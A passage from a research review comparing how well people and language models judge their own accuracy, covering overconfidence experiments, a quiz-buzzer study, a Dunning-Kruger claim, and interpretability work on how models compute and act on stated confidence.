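Xu and colleagues compared their models with people who had answered different questions. Other studies gave people and models the same task. People and models were both overconfident on most of these tasks, and neither was consistently better calibrated. The difference between them depended heavily on the model, the task and the kind of participants.

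### Forecasts, sketches and trivia

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies run between November 2023 and March 2025. The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and typed the same tasks into the free versions of well-known chatbots. Respondents rated how likely each answer was to be right and estimated their total score. People earned a few cents for right answers and accurate estimates.

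Two of the studies concerned events that had not happened yet. In the first, 502 people each predicted the winners of one week's games in the National Football League, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard made one set of predictions a week. People picked 60.6% of the winners. After making their picks but before the games, they had estimated that they would get 58.7% right. ChatGPT picked 66.4% and estimated 67.1%. Bard picked 56.7% and estimated 65.7%, but with only ten sets of predictions, this 9-point gap narrowly missed statistical significance.

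In the second study, 106 people predicted the winners of nine Academy Awards the day before the 2024 ceremony, and two chatbots did so 15 times each. On average, people got 3.65 right and estimated 4.29, ChatGPT-3.5 got 5.20 right and estimated 5.83, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra got 6.13 right and estimated the same. The paper describes only the people as overconfident, although ChatGPT-3.5 overestimated by almost as much (0.63 awards against 0.64). The paper acknowledges that 15 runs were too few to detect a difference of that size.

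The other three studies tested what respondents could recognise or knew. In one, 164 people guessed what quick amateur drawings showed, as in the party game Pictionary. Another used trivia that is hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season (69 did). The last used trivia about an unnamed American university, such as whether the women's basketball team had higher grades than the men's. Each trivia study had 110 human participants. Each chatbot did the drawing task 30 times and the trivia tasks 100 times.

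Respondents began with a short practice round, in which they learned the correct answers. They then estimated their score on the main round, completed it without feedback, and estimated their score again. In the table, "error" is the average gap between a respondent's estimated and actual score, whether the estimate was too high or too low.

| Task and respondent | Right | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after |
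|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20 drawings** | | | | | |
| People | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 | 1.47 | 3.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 | 9.10 | 13.47 |
| **22 general trivia questions** | | | | | |
| People | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 | 3.51 | 3.72 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 | 3.39 | 3.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 | 4.94 | 6.65 |
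| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 | 2.15 | 1.44 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 | 2.50 | 2.07 |
| **30 university questions** | | | | | |
| People | 15.45 | 17.96 | 16.72 | 4.84 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 16.30 | 22.69 | 22.92 | 6.39 | 6.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.68 | 17.75 | 20.24 | 1.57 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.28 | 18.94 | 20.26 | 1.08 | 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.10 | 18.04 | 17.48 | 3.98 | 3.64 |

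Overestimating beforehand was common, but people's estimates for the general trivia were about right, and Sonnet's estimates were too low in both studies that included it.

The error columns need care because they compare many people with repeated runs of one model. On the general trivia, people's average estimate beforehand was 0.4 questions too low, but individuals were off by 3.5 questions on average, since some estimated far too high and others far too low. ChatGPT-4o was off by 3.4, nearly always because it estimated too high. Cash and colleagues count people and ChatGPT as equally accurate, although averaging many estimates would remove most of the people's error and almost none of ChatGPT's. They also warn that repeated runs of a chatbot are not independent as different people are, which makes the significance tests less reliable.

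Confidence best distinguished right from wrong answers on the drawings, where people had an AUROC of 0.79, ChatGPT-4 0.76 and Gemini 0.74. On the general trivia, Sonnet reached 0.65 and people only 0.50. This is weak evidence that Sonnet was better at judging what it knew, because people got only 52% of those two-option questions right. That is close to guessing, and guessing alone would keep their AUROC near 0.5.

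People and models were sometimes overconfident about the same items. Across the drawings, people's overconfidence correlated with ChatGPT's at 0.91. The correlations between people and the four models ranged from 0.51 to 0.67 on the university questions and were close to zero on the general trivia.

### Adjusting after the task

The results were mixed on whether people and models adjusted their expectations afterwards. People's error fell significantly on the drawings, but the fall narrowly missed significance on the university questions, and there was no improvement on the general trivia. Haiku's error fell significantly in both of its studies and Sonnet's in one of two. ChatGPT and Gemini never improved, and Gemini got worse every time. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's article publicising the study for Carnegie Mellon University, where the researchers worked, gives a simpler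 account in which only the people seemed able to adjust.

Even on the drawings, people's average overestimate shrank only from 0.72 to 0.49. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), a conference poster on the early studies, reported that this change was not significant. Individual estimates did, however, come significantly closer to individual scores.

The direction of the changes suggests a simpler explanation for many of them. People and Haiku lowered their average estimates after every task, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet raised theirs, so whether the change helped depended largely on where they started. Raising its estimate made Sonnet more accurate on the general trivia, where its first estimate had been too low, but less accurate on the university questions, where its first estimate had been about right. Lowering their estimates helped people on the two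 tasks where they had started too high, but on the general trivia it left them expecting fewer right answers than guessing would give.

Shifting every estimate by the same amount can reduce the average error by no more than that amount. On the university questions, people lowered their estimates by 1.24 and their error fell by 0.56, so a general loss of confidence could explain the whole improvement. The same is true of every improvement by Haiku and Sonnet. On the drawings, people lowered their estimates by only 0.23 but their error fell by 0.59, so some of them must have changed their estimates in ways that suited their own scores. This is the best evidence in the study that people learned something from doing the task, although their estimates also became less extreme, which could account for part of the improvement.

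It is less clear what the models could have learned from. Nobody told the models or the people which answers in the main round were right. In the Psychonomic Society podcast *The overconfidence of LLMs*, Oppenheimer explains that people can draw on how hard each question felt, and he thinks that models lack this feeling. A person who stared at a drawing for 15 seconds without an idea has good reason to expect a low score. A chatbot's context would contain its guesses and its stated confidence in each, but no record of effort. It could estimate its score by adding up those ratings, but the estimate would be only as good as the ratings. For example, a model that rated twenty wrong guesses at 70% each would estimate that it got 14 right.

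The practice round gave the models better evidence, because it included the correct answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised fewer than one drawing in twenty in the main round. If the five practice drawings were equally hard, it would usually have got all five wrong and seen the correct answers, but it still estimated, on average, that it would get 10 of the next twenty right. Its failure to use evidence in its context is more revealing than the later rise to 14.4, which came without feedback. But this result comes from a 2024 model on a task it could barely do. An experiment could test learning directly by giving feedback during the main round and checking whether estimates rose and fell with each run's actual score.

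### Constructed reasoning questions

The people in these studies were often close to guessing. People did better in an experiment by Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), reported in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, which also found a larger difference between people and models. The researchers used logical rules to combine facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. For example, if one fact places a person in Kyoto and another places Kyoto in Japan, it follows that the person is in Japan. GPT-4o turned the results into 10,000 yes-or-no questions, which were designed to be unlikely to appear in the models' training data.

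Five models answered all the questions, and their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 22 to 59 percentage points. The paper summarises this as models overestimating their chance of being right by 20% to 60%.

For the comparison with people, the researchers picked 2,000 questions and checked by hand that the wording was clear. In January 2025, 588 people recruited through Prolific answered ten of these questions each and gave the probability that each answer was right. A payment rule made it worthwhile to report that probability honestly. The main analysis covers 545 of them and gives these results:

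| Respondent | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | +4 points |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | +15 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | +24 points |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | +26 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | +33 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | +60 points |

(The figures are rounded, so some rows do not subtract exactly.)

GPT-4o is the most useful comparison because its accuracy was almost the same as people's, but its overconfidence was more than six times as large. People used the confidence scale very differently, choosing 50% to show they were guessing in nearly 35% of their answers.

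The main analysis left out 43 people who had rated their confidence below 50% on at least half their questions, which makes little sense when there are only two options. Leaving them out raised people's average confidence slightly, so it cannot explain why people appear less overconfident than models.

Other features of the experiment may have widened the gap. People earned money for honest confidence figures, and the models did not. The models had to explain their reasoning and list the facts behind it before giving a probability, whereas people only had to answer and give a figure. The answer key may also contain errors. GPT-3.5 scored well below the 50% that guessing would give, which points to a systematic problem in either the model's answers or the questions. Accuracy was higher on the hand-checked questions than on the full set, at 81% compared with 73% for o1 and 68% compared with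 63% for GPT-4o. Some of their apparent overconfidence on the full set may therefore come from unclear questions.

People and GPT-4o were about equally overconfident when they were surest. At 100% confidence, people were right 81% of the time, and the trend fitted to GPT-4o's answers on the full set gives 80%. At lower confidence, GPT-4o was more overconfident than people. Its accuracy fell by about 26 points for every 10-point drop in confidence, so it was right only about 54% of the time at 90% confidence, while people were right 54% of the time at 50% confidence. Nearly all of GPT-4o's confidence ratings were in a narrow band near the top of the scale.

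### What a model's advice does to people's confidence

In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues tested whether the models' overconfidence spreads to people who take their advice. Participants answered ten of the same questions, gave their confidence, and could then revise both. One group revised without help. Another first saw the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and a third saw the model's answer together with its stated confidence. The analysis covers 1,161 people.

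| What participants saw | Accuracy, before and after | Confidence, before and after | Overconfidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8%, 65.2% | 68.1%, 69.2% | 3.3, 4.0 points |
| Model's answer | 63.0%, 69.0% | 66.7%, 77.7% | 3.7, 8.7 points |
| Answer and confidence | 62.4%, 69.9% | 68.5%, 84.5% | 6.1, 14.6 points |

The advice made people more accurate, but their confidence rose about twice as much as their accuracy. Seeing the model's confidence raised their own further, with no significant additional gain in accuracy. Most of these changes came from people who had been unsure at first, while those who had been confident hardly changed.

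Advice was most harmful when the model's confidence was 80% to 90%, which sounds fairly sure but was low for these models. It did not improve people's accuracy, while their overconfidence rose by 13 points when they saw only the answer and by 16 when they also saw the confidence. A possible reason is that, in trends fitted to the models' own answers, GPT-4o and o1 were right less than half the time at 85% confidence, so people who took such a figure literally would trust the answer far too much.

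The experiment found that advice from these models increased overconfidence. It had no group that received advice from another person, so it does not show that equally accurate human advice would have done less harm.

### Deciding when to answer as clues accumulate

People often have to decide when they know enough to act, and one type of quiz competition tests this. A moderator reads out clues to a single answer, starting with the hardest, and a team may interrupt at any point with a buzzer. A team that answers early gets in before its opponent, but a wrong answer loses points. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) used this format to compare 17 teams of experienced players with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The 93 matches used 243 questions, and 55 of the matches were between people and a model.

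The researchers collected each model's best guess and token-probability confidence after every clue in advance, and set a confidence threshold for each model. When a model's confidence passed its threshold, a buzzer sounded and the moderator announced the model's guess.

At their peak, the best quarter of the human teams buzzed correctly more than twice as often as the best model. GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed with wrong answers considerably more often than the human teams, especially early on, when they had little information. One question about the novelist Alice Walker mentioned her trip to the home town of Zora Neale Hurston, another writer. GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", and the human players correctly answered "Alice Walker".

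People might have buzzed correctly more often because they knew more, so Sung and colleagues also asked 15 players to guess after every clue on a separate set of questions and mark whether they would buzz. When their guess was right, people would buzz more than half the time on most questions, while the models stayed below 45%. When the guess was wrong, the models were typically more likely than people to buzz. As clues accumulated, people became more likely to buzz on a correct guess and the models less likely. Players in the lower three skill quartiles knew fewer answers than the best models for most of each question, but still usually made better decisions about when to answer.

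The comparison favours people in two ways. Writers composed the questions while watching GPT-3.5's guesses, and revised them until it stayed wrong almost to the end of each question. The players were also practised at judging when to buzz, so their results reveal little about people in general. In addition, the researchers had tuned the models' confidence thresholds for buzzing on ordinary quiz questions, which were easier for the models. A threshold that is too low for harder questions produces rash answers even if the model's confidence ranks its guesses well. GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong buzzes than the human players in every subject, which is hard to reconcile with the general conclusion.

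Sung and colleagues also propose a score, CalScore, that takes human performance into account. For a single question it is

CalScore = 1 − r(average over clues of (1 − hₜ) × gₜ × cₜ)

Here cₜ is the model's confidence after clue t, and gₜ is 1 if its guess is right and −1 if it is wrong. hₜ is meant to represent the share of human teams that have already answered correctly, and r rescales the average to between 0 and 1. A confident wrong answer therefore worsens the score most when no human team knows the answer yet and a user would be least able to spot the mistake. Lower scores are better, and those based on stated confidence ranged from 0.588 for GPT-4 to 0.881 for Mistral.

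CalScore depends on accuracy as well as calibration, because a model can get a perfect score only by being right, fully confident and ahead of every human team. The researchers calculated both CalScore and ECE only for models. The evidence that people were better calibrated comes from their decisions to buzz, which show whether a team's confidence passed some level but not what that level was.

Experts and models looked more alike on a neuroscience test. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, both chose between two versions of a research abstract, and both were right more often when they were more confident. This is discrimination in the terms used here, though the paper calls it calibration. The paper measured the models' confidence by how much more probable they rated one version than the other, and ranked the differences, so there was no percentage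 to compare with accuracy.

### The Dunning-Kruger comparison

Several researchers have compared overconfidence in models to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the people who perform worst overestimate themselves most. In Justin Kruger and David Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), participants in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic scored, on average, at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skills to do a task well as to recognise that they have done it badly, so someone who does not know a rule of grammar cannot notice that she has broken it.

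Critics object that regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, can produce the same pattern. As with the hard-easy effect, luck alone can make low scorers look overconfident and high scorers underconfident on a single test, even if they all judge their ability perfectly. This difference would disappear on a second test because each group's luck would average out. Researchers can therefore remove the effect of luck by sorting people by their scores on one test and measuring their overestimation on another.

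A second test cannot by itself show that weak performers are worse at judging their own work, as Kruger and Dunning's explanation requires. If everyone expects to get 60% right whatever their ability, the weakest will overestimate their scores the most on every test, even though the strongest judge their own work no better. Testing the explanation therefore needs a separate measure of how well people judge their own work.

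Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, claim to find the effect in models. They tested four models and no people. They asked each model 1,500 questions from each of four standard test sets, for 24,000 trials in total, and asked it to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
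| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | +18.6 points | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | +10.6 points | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | +27.0 points | 0.272 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | +72.4 points | 0.726 |

The claim concerns a relationship between models, and only four were tested. The 6,000 questions per model leave an uncertainty of only about 1 point in accuracy, but they don't make up for the small number of models. Nearly all the evidence for the relationship comes from Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Among the other three, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

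The result can also be explained without assuming that the weakest model had a special lack of insight. Three of the four models had an average confidence between 95% and 100%, so the least accurate model was bound to have the largest gap between confidence and accuracy. Kimi K2's confidence was slightly better correlated with being right (0.10) than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.01), the most accurate model. Kruger and Dunning's explanation would predict the opposite.

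Kimi K2's scores may be unreliable. It got 6.6% right on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best of four endings to a passage, when guessing would give about 25%. A model can score that low if the scoring program fails to recognise the format of its answers. The paper also reports two impossible standard deviations, a measure of spread, for the models' confidence. Haiku's is 41.0, but figures from 0 to 100 with an average of 86 cannot have a standard deviation above about 35. Gemini 2.5 Pro's has the same problem. Ghosh and Panday take Haiku's wide spread as a sign that it adjusts its confidence sensibly, but the reported figure can't support that because it is impossible.

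Sun and colleagues use the term "Dunning-Kruger effect" for a different pattern, in which models in their experiment were more overconfident on answers they were less sure of. That pattern is a difference between answers from the same model, whereas the Dunning-Kruger effect is a difference between respondents of different ability. Their suggested explanation, which they did not test, is that a person may recognise the name of a Roman emperor and realise how little she knows about Rome, while a model cannot detect what its training data lacked. In the podcast, Oppenheimer compares Gemini on the drawing task to people who are "unskilled and unaware of it". The comparison is fair for that model on that task, since Gemini got almost everything wrong and estimated that it had done well. Establishing a general effect would require testing many models of varying ability, using one set of questions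 to rank them and another to measure their overconfidence, and comparing how well each could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Moore's studies of 2026

None of these experiments separates all three kinds of overconfidence in people and models. Don Moore, who distinguished the three kinds with Healy, has listed two studies on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers invite forecasts of their results before releasing them. The platform had posted no results for either study by October 2026.

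*Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) measures overprecision. Respondents spread their belief over the possible answers, and the study calculates how far that belief is spread from its centre, on average. A respondent is overprecise if, for example, the average spread is only 6 but the true answers are on average 10 away from the centre.

The second study, described on the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* page, measures all three kinds of overconfidence with one task. People and models guessed how others had answered survey questions, as contestants do on the American TV quiz show *Family Feud*, and then estimated how well they and others had done. The platform is accepting forecasts of the study's results until 30 November 2026.

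## What a model's stated confidence reports

Most of the results so far rest on confidence figures that models wrote when asked. When a person says "I am 90% sure", listeners usually take it as a report of that person's certainty. A language model might write the same words because it has computed something about that particular answer, or because people who give such answers tend to sound that sure. These two explanations are hard to tell apart because a model computes everything it writes from internal signals. The useful questions are whether the figure depends on a signal about the particular answer and, if so, what that signal tracks.

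### The case for imitation

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a confidence figure is more generated text, and that a model learns from human writing how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. All three are affiliated with a company, and their paper argues for a rival kind of model, but their point about confidence does not depend on that. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), describes earlier experiments on how phrases such as "I'm sure" and "Wikipedia says" affect a model's confidence. The results suggested that models' confidence scores mimic the language of the training text.

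Other findings fit this view. Asking a model to play someone of a different age or gender changed its confidence estimates but hardly changed its accuracy. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) points out that a model asked the same question twice may give one answer with 100% confidence and a different answer with 95%. At most one of the answers can be right, so the two figures cannot belong to one consistent set of probabilities.

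Predicting text may not be enough to teach a model to express doubt. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on classical Chinese, with no further training to follow instructions. An internal signal of uncertainty grew stronger during training, but the model never put uncertainty into words. This is only one specialised model, and the paper also cites 2022 work in which researchers trained GPT-3 to state well-calibrated confidence, so a model can learn to do it.

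### The case for an internal signal

Testing the opposite view requires looking inside a model. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for that token. The activations at one token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used this one-way flow. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google DeepMind, a trivia question and the answer it had produced earlier, followed by a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. The activations at the line break could not reflect the later request. If the model worked out its confidence only when asked, changing those activations in a "confident" direction should have had no effect on the rating.

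The researchers tested this with activation steering. They subtracted the model's average activations on low-confidence questions from those on high-confidence ones, then added the difference to its activations at the line break in new runs. Adding the difference raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. Making these changes one token later had no effect.

The researchers also copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a run on a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Because any foreign activations might disturb a run, they also swapped activations between questions with similar confidence, and those swaps had a smaller effect. They then blocked the last token of the prompt from accessing the question and answer. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition.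 Blocking its access to the line break changed about 21%. Gemma seems to have assessed the answer while processing it, then retrieved that assessment when asked for its confidence.

The stored assessment reflected more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The researchers call the assessment a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Even so, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

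These experiments count against the idea that the figure is a stock phrase produced on request. The stored assessment could still be a subtler kind of imitation, a learned estimate of how sure people sound about such answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), however, found that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. A measure taken from their token probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better. The paper concludes that these models contain information about whether their answers are right, but that it does not reach the written figure.

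### How training shifts confidence

The first stage of training encourages calibrated token probabilities. At each step, the model receives a penalty equal to −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that a certain token follows in 70% of similar passages. The average penalty is then

−0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

This is lowest, at 0.61, when q is 0.7. A model that gave the token 95% would have an average penalty of 0.93.

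An early study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), found that token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after the further training that prepared it for conversation. On a set of exam questions, the model's token probabilities were well calibrated before that training and clearly less so afterwards.

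*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extended the comparison to models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It measured confidence in the meaning of an answer, not its exact wording. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some of the smallest. Both further training and written reasoning could destroy this calibration. On mathematics problems, base models that reasoned before answering became underconfident, so human ratings cannot be the only cause of miscalibration.

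Unlike those studies, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) asked models to state their confidence, both before and after training on preference ratings. The stated figures were spread over the scale before training, but most were near the top afterwards. Yet *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites work from 2023 in which the stated confidence of models trained this way could be better calibrated than their token probabilities. Both results can hold if the training raises stated confidence but does more damage to the calibration of token probabilities.

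Human ratings of replies may explain this. Developers often use them to train a reward model, a program that scores replies in place of a person. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that one reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with an added expression of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Human raters also marked down hedging but did not favour expressions of certainty. Training on such ratings therefore discourages hedging more than it rewards sounding certain. This evidence is about wording, though, and penalising hedging does not necessarily raise the percentage a model gives when a user asks how confident it is.

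Test scoring also favours guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing is never worse than declining to answer. If a wrong answer lost three points, a guess would score p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. Developers who train models to do well on the usual tests may therefore train them to guess. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew.

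This argument explains guessing better than it explains high stated confidence. If a test marks only the answer, a model could guess every time, add "20% sure", and lose no marks. Kalai and colleagues also argue that some errors are unavoidable in pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if it is well calibrated on average.

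Reasoning models get further training in which a program rewards them for correct final answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) cites evidence that this worsens calibration when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. The paper adds a reward for agreement among a model's correct answers to a question and disagreement among its incorrect ones, and reports better calibration and discrimination. The cited evidence seems to conflict with the reasoning models' better calibration on LifeEval, but the LifeEval comparison did not isolate the effect of the reward.

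### Whether confidence affects what a model does

If a confidence signal reflects more than a model's choice of words, it should influence other behaviour, such as declining to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in four phases in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They used GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, and turned 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions with four options. For example, the options for a question about who received a certain engineering award in 2010 were three people and "Golden Gate".

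In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options and could not yet decline to answer. The researchers measured confidence in each answer from the token probabilities, then adjusted it with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant chosen on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4o the constant was 4.1, which would reduce a probability of 99% to about 57% if the other three options shared the remainder equally. GPT-4o's unadjusted probabilities were therefore far too extreme. It answered 63.7% of the questions correctly.

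The second phase added a fifth option, abstaining, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. Each 10-point increase in its confidence from the first phase predicted a drop of about 12 points in its chance of abstaining, and at about 77% confidence it was equally likely to answer or abstain. In a combined analysis, the standardised effect of confidence was 0.99, about ten times that of question difficulty, the availability of relevant information, or any feature of the wording.

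Abstaining made GPT-4o only slightly more reliable. It declined more than half of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, a gain of about 5 points. If it had answered every question and been as accurate as in the first phase, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right.

This kind of correlation does not show that confidence causes abstention, because some other feature of the question, such as an unfamiliar name, might lower confidence and separately trigger abstention. Steering can test for causation because researchers change the internal signal while keeping the question the same. In the third phase, they steered Gemma 3 27B just before it answered. It abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Steering towards high confidence made the model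 answer more questions, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering to 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering.

The experiment shows that an internal signal related to confidence controls abstention, but it does not show that this signal is an estimate of correctness. The researchers built the steering signal by contrasting questions on which the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions on which the two were close. The signal therefore contained the preference for answering over abstaining, as well as any confidence in the answer. They also estimated that 67% of the effect came through a shift of probability from the abstain option to the others, and 26% through a change in how the model used its confidence. The larger share is less informative because Gemma picked the most probable option, so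 a large enough shift away from abstaining is the same as a decision to answer.

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o's behaviour depended about equally on the threshold and on its confidence from the first phase, with standardised effects of 1.03 and 1.09. The threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly

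1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. At 80% confidence this gives 46%. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would not begin to abstain until the threshold reached 80%, so GPT-4o was very cautious by this measure. However, the instruction told it to use its own estimate, which need not match the figure that the researchers calculated. The multiplier was 1.05 for the DeepSeek model but only 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma had largely ignored the original instruction, and the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made it abstain most at a threshold of 100%.

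After the first phase, they had also asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In all four models, this rating helped predict abstention even after they took token probabilities into account. But it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Commitment and correctness

That result raised the question of what the ratings tracked. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026), a model answered a question and then rated its confidence. In a separate run, it saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to an imaginary user, or to abstain and say "I don't know". Neither the question nor the request for a rating mentioned this later choice.

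For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated the usual AUROC for correctness and a second AUROC, the probability that an answer the model committed to had a higher rating than one it withheld. The table covers four models without written reasoning (GPT-4o, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3) on two sets of questions.

| Confidence measure | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for commitment minus AUROC for correctness | Median difference |
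|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Stated, ten levels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |

(The last median leaves out Gemma 4 on one set, where it gave 100 for more than 98% of its answers.)

A model's stated confidence predicted whether it would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well, and predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. The pattern held when Kumaran removed the prompt's warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although GPT-4o's abstention rate on the SimpleQA questions fell from 72% to 35%.

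The difference could arise even if stated confidence were only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives half its answers 90% confidence and half 60%, and withholds every answer at 60%. Its ratings predict commitment perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. They predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because some answers at 90% are wrong and many at 60% are right. The difference of 0.30 is larger than any in the table.

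Kumaran therefore fitted a straight line that predicted an answer's stated confidence from its token-probability confidence, and examined the residual, the part of stated confidence that the line did not predict. If the line predicted 70% and the model stated 85%, the residual was +15 points. He reasoned that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual would be noise and predict nothing. If stated confidence also reflected a readiness to commit, the residual should predict commitment but not correctness.

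The results fitted the second prediction. For the ten-level ratings, the residual predicted commitment with a median AUROC of 0.64 in the main text and 0.67 in the supplement, but it predicted correctness only at chance (0.49). The reverse analysis removed stated confidence from the token probabilities, and the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and commitment (0.63). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer, though he accepts that it contains some information about correctness.

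The residual could also predict commitment and not correctness if both the rating and the later choice came from a mistaken estimate of correctness. It would predict nothing only if errors in the rating were unrelated to the later choice. Suppose a model overrates answers that contain a famous name. It would state more confidence in those answers and commit to them more often, but they would not be right more often. Kumaran also controlled for whether each answer was right and, on one set, for how hard the question was, but these controls would not remove such errors.

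The procedure may have strengthened the connection between the rating and the choice. The prompts for both showed the model an answer labelled as its own, while the token probabilities came from the run that produced the answer. Since models can be more confident in answers labelled as theirs, the label could have affected the rating and the choice in similar ways.

Kumaran repeated the main comparison with four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, on four sets of questions. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 94%. Stated confidence predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median difference of 0.16. The contrast with token probabilities was less clear. These were available for only seven combinations, and in four of them stated confidence predicted correctness better than the probabilities did. Because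 the written reasoning often determines the answer before the final token, Kumaran measured the probabilities after 95% of the reasoning on two of the question sets.

### Evidence from inside Gemma

Kumaran then looked for readiness to commit in the activations of Gemma 4 31B, using linear probes, which predict an outcome from a weighted sum of activations. He applied them to activations from immediately after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt offering a choice. Their AUROC was 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later commit, but only 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was right. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, respectively.

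Some difference between the two was to be expected, because the choice is the model's own output, computed from text it had largely processed already, whereas correctness depends on facts it may never have learned. The more informative result is that the signal was already distinct before anyone had asked for a decision. The answers fell into two clusters along the direction that predicted the choice, and the smaller cluster contained 15.7% of them, close to the 15.3% that Gemma later withheld. The directions that predicted commitment and correctness were almost perpendicular, so an answer's position on one was little help in predicting its position on the other. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a 2026 paper from another group, reports a similar result, with perpendicular directions for calibration and stated confidence.

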